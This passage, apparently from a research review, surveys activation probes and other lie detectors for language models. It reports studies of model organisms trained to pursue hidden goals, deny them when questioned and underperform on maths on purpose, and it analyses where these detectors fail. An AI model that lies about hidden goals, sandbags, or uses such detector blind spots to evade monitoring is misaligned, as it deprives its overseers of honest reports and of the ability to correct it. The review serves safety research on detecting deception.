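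Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. This often works for animals, because their wants are fairly obvious and we can then infer their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both the wants and the beliefs. A chat model also does little except talk, so there are few actions to compare with its words.

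In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested two published methods of reading beliefs from activations and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. They treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question, but argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do. Part of the difficulty is that truth probes learn from labels for what is true, while a lie detector needs labels for what the model believes.

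### One feature or a hundred

Even with perfect labels, a model might have no deception feature for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks because its search produces them, although no part of the program represents "discovered attack". They don't think language models work in quite this way, but they expect simpler forms of deception to have separate mechanisms.

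In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) examined how many directions in a model could be used to decode deception. They had six models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, generate arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The best probes were more than 90 per cent accurate. Using INLP, the repeated deletion method from amnesic probing, they found about 20 such directions in Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen 14B.

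These counts don't mean that a model has 100 kinds of deception. The count depends heavily on the deletion method, and LEACE would delete only one direction. Some of the directions may reflect confounders such as vagueness or poor fluency, which could well be more common in arguments for wrong answers. Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is true deception.

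The result does show that many directions can separate the same training labels, so the choice among them affects how well a probe transfers. In Yoo and Skapars' experiments, five principal components of the role-play data helped on more than one of the new tests. A language model rated the components for generality based on descriptions of them. It gave its top rating to three of the five that helped, but to only one of the five that the original probe weighted most heavily.

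Choosing the components that best separated the classes in the test data didn't guarantee transfer. A probe built from those components, with weights fitted on role-play, did worse than chance on the test of deliberate underperformance. A direction can evidently be informative in both settings but relate to the label differently in each. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

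### Knowing falsehood instead of intent

The strongest evidence that broader training data can help comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They don't try to detect intent. Their target is a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes is false, which leaves out true statements chosen to mislead. They count a model as believing something if any of these conditions holds:

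1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
2. The model reliably says it once a pressure or incentive to say the opposite has been taken out of the prompt.
3. The model did well on training data that required it to internalise the belief.

Smith and colleagues, who had considered the same target, point out that falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception but that the earlier difficulties still apply. A model can produce a falsehood by reflex, a line in a play may not be an assertion, and a prompt can change the model's belief. The second condition is vulnerable to the Qwen problem. The third condition is vulnerable to reflexes, because a model might do well on the training data without forming the belief. The first condition is the safest, and Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training set almost entirely on it.

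The set, called FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which produces four combinations:

| Original answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

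If the four cases are equally common, neither the word "yes", nor the presence of an earlier lie, nor any weighted sum of the two predicts the label. Training on both allies and rivals likewise removed the correlation between truth and the prescribed answer. A probe that responded only to earlier misconduct, or to talk of fraud, would be right half the time.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts, controlled for length and message count, and capped each source at 8,000 transcripts. Where they had on-policy lies, they added off-policy replies so that a probe couldn't use the difference as a shortcut. They estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong. That estimate comes from another model applying a similar definition, so it measures how consistently the definition was applied, not whether it captures belief. They don't name role-play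 or compliance among their controls, although the variety of sources should weaken both. Few transcripts contain any reasoning, and most of the scenarios are artificial.

Their scoring method may reduce leakage further. After the reply under test, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's answer, and subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". If a leaky probe adds 1 for a false answer and 0.8 for role-play, a truthful reply in character scores 0.8 with "Yes" and 1.8 with "No". The difference is −1, the same as for a truthful reply out of character. A lie gives +1 whether or not the model is in character.

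The subtraction cancels only leakage that affects both answers equally. It wouldn't help if the persona changed the meaning of the question, as might happen when a committed flat-earther is asked about having called the Earth round. The most complex probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. Because it isn't linear, even a simple leak may not cancel exactly.

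### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on falsehoods that the transcript reveals, then tested them on falsehoods that it doesn't. They ran the tests on eight model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known unwanted trait. Each is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that pursues a hidden goal and denies it when asked. Seven come from *Did you lie?*. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to steer certain customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power.

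They asked each organism about its own goal and about the goals of the others. The answer "I have no such goal" is a lie when the goal is the organism's own and true otherwise, so a monitor that sees only the text can't tell whether the organism is lying. The researchers kept a lie only if the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, revealed the goal. They removed that reasoning before scoring.

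The table compares the transformer probe with the model's self-report, which is how much more probability the model gives to "No" than to "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

| What the organism denies | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe catches at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflecting requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
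| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming that the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assuming that the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Failing maths questions on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. This is a considerable improvement on the earlier probes, which had little success with trained liars. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 can still have a low detection rate at a strict threshold, and the median detection rate was only 40 per cent. The self-report did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908, and beat it on four organisms. The self-report requires only the probabilities of two words, without activations or a training set.

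Within one organism, the lies and the honest denials concern different topics, and only the lies concern a topic on which the organism learned to issue denials, so a probe could be responding to either difference. Comparing the same denial from two organisms keeps the topic fixed and gave an AUROC of 0.995, but the activations then come from two different models, and a detector can learn to tell models apart. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes a detector that caught 89 per cent of cases in a mixed set of models and 2 per cent when all the text came from the same model. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes never saw labels for these denials, so they couldn't have learned such a shortcut from them, though a constant difference between the two organisms could still separate the scores.

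The Bird Labs model allows a cleaner comparison. A single line in its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free user. The model promotes Bird Labs only to enterprise customers but denies having this goal to both groups, and its training included interrogations under both conditions. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers and 2 per cent of those to free users, so familiarity with the topic can't explain most of the signal. It may explain some, because denials about Bird Labs to free users still tended to score higher than other honest denials (AUROC 0.745). A trace of the enterprise goal could also explain this.

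Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is correct about the persona, but an auditor who tests the model on a free account would still get no alarm and may wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden goals.

They explain the failure on maths similarly, suggesting that the organism may not believe, when asked, that it underperforms on purpose. In support, they report that another method, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations, also performed worst on this organism. When they first showed the organism giving a deliberately wrong answer, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

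This last experiment is weaker than it looks because every lie, but no honest denial, now followed a visible example of the hidden behaviour, which made earlier misconduct a confounder. The example also put evidence of the lie into the transcript, making the case more like the training data. In addition, the chain of thought had mentioned the goal in every lie that was kept. If a low score counts as evidence that the belief is missing, no result on this organism could count against the probe.

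The researchers ran two other tests without specially trained organisms. In one, they asked a model a quiz question ten times to establish its answer, then planted a hint that changed the answer. In the other, they asked politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often repeat the government's position. Probes did very well on both tests with all but the smallest models, and had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the political questions. But the researchers discarded between 81 and 92 per cent of the political answers as too ambiguous, and the remaining honest answers came from as few as 2 of the 90 questions, so differences in topic could have contributed to the result.

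### When broader data did not help

*Did you lie?* had reported much weaker results on models trained to lie. Its researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, worried that earlier model organisms might not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just be repeating a phrase.

They therefore built 13 organisms and checked that the hidden beliefs affected behaviour elsewhere. For example, the organism that assumes its user is a woman translates "I was very pleased" into French with feminine endings, but denies knowing the user's gender. On new questions of this kind, the organisms with a secret about gender acted on it in 60 per cent of cases with one base model and 78 per cent with the other.

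Detectors that worked on prompted lies mostly failed here. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the probe based on the question "did you lie?". The instruction probe's drop comes partly from its threshold, which was set on ordinary requests and no longer separated lies from honest replies. The probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75. The researchers also found a discrepancy in the published code for setting that threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught in the original tests from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

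A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. *Did you lie?* points out that such circularity is hard to avoid. Proving that a model holds a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that somebody can detect in some way. Hollinsworth and colleagues selected their lies by the same rule, so neither study tests lies where the model's reasoning doesn't reveal its belief.

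On the seven shared organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best probe in *Did you lie?*. They caution that the two studies differ in their questions, honest examples and base models. The 0.94 also comes from transcripts that still include the chain of thought. Their single-layer linear probes reached medians between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer, so roughly half of the advantage, or more, may come from the more complex probe rather than the larger dataset.

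Other work gives less reason to expect that varied training data will be enough. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings that tempt a model to lie. They fine-tuned models to answer whether a reply was a lie, which changes the model's weights instead of fitting a probe to its activations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning, and combining more kinds of training data didn't help.

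Detectors transferred to settings that resembled their training data on the surface. A detector trained on models that deny being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that play chess badly on purpose, because both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

Noise in Hopkins and colleagues' labels may partly explain why broader training data helped in one study and not in the other, though the methods differ too much to be sure. About a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them with full information. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model being tested that a star marks the right answer. It then picked a wrong answer with a star and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. The researchers labelled this a lie, but the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice.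 If so, no detector could find a belief that the explanation contradicts. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest reports that all five linear probes it tested ranked replies in reverse on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

AI laboratories have developed activation probes for production use. One system that Hollinsworth and colleagues cite, Constitutional Classifiers++, defends against jailbreaks, attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Its labels are easier to verify than labels for lying, because a person can usually tell from the text whether a request seeks forbidden help. Hopkins and colleagues describe research rather than a deployed monitor. They found that asking a large model directly often worked better than their specialised detector.

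*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids judging an agent's intent and instead checks its reports against records of what it did. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' work on agents, the best probes caught more steps of a secret side task than text monitors did at the same false-positive rate.

### How many alarms would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, prepare for rarity in training by using as few as one positive example, but they test on sets in which half the examples are positive. In use, the share of alarms that are right is

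pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of replies that are deceptive, r is the share of those that the probe flags, and f is the share of honest replies that it flags.

The table applies this to 100,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive, using illustrative rates. The 94 per cent detection rate, with 2 per cent false positives, is the Bird Labs result, the best of the eight, and 40 per cent is the median. The frequency of deception and both role-play figures are invented, though Gupta and colleagues measured false-positive rates far above 30 per cent on some kinds of fiction.

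| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% detection, 2% false positives | 94 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| The same, but 5% of traffic is role-play with 30% false positives | 94 | 3,398 | 2.7% |
| The same role-play, with no other false positives at all | 94 | 1,500 | 5.9% |
| 40% detection, 2% false positives, no special role-play rate | 40 | 1,998 | 2.0% |

In the first case a reviewer reads about 22 flagged replies for every lie, and in the second about 37. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1 per cent. In the third row, one confounder, role-play, would make 94 per cent of the alarms false even if the probe never wrongly flagged an ordinary reply.

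Sending each alarm to a second detector helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the second detector has the same rates as the first in the role-play case. Of the alarms that both raise, 15 per cent are correct if their errors are independent, but only 5 per cent are if the second misfires on exactly the same role-play as the first. Two probes fitted to similar data could easily share a confounder that causes them to make the same mistakes.

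*Did you lie?* distinguishes this kind of use, where a detector is one of several tools that direct attention, from a more ambitious one, where a developer concludes from the readings that a model probably has no hidden goal. That conclusion would depend on the probe not flagging anything. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, asks about it once, and gets a denial that the probe doesn't flag. With the median detection rate of 40 per cent, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to 38 per cent. With the Bird Labs rate it falls to about 6 per cent, but only if the auditor happened to ask as an enterprise customer.
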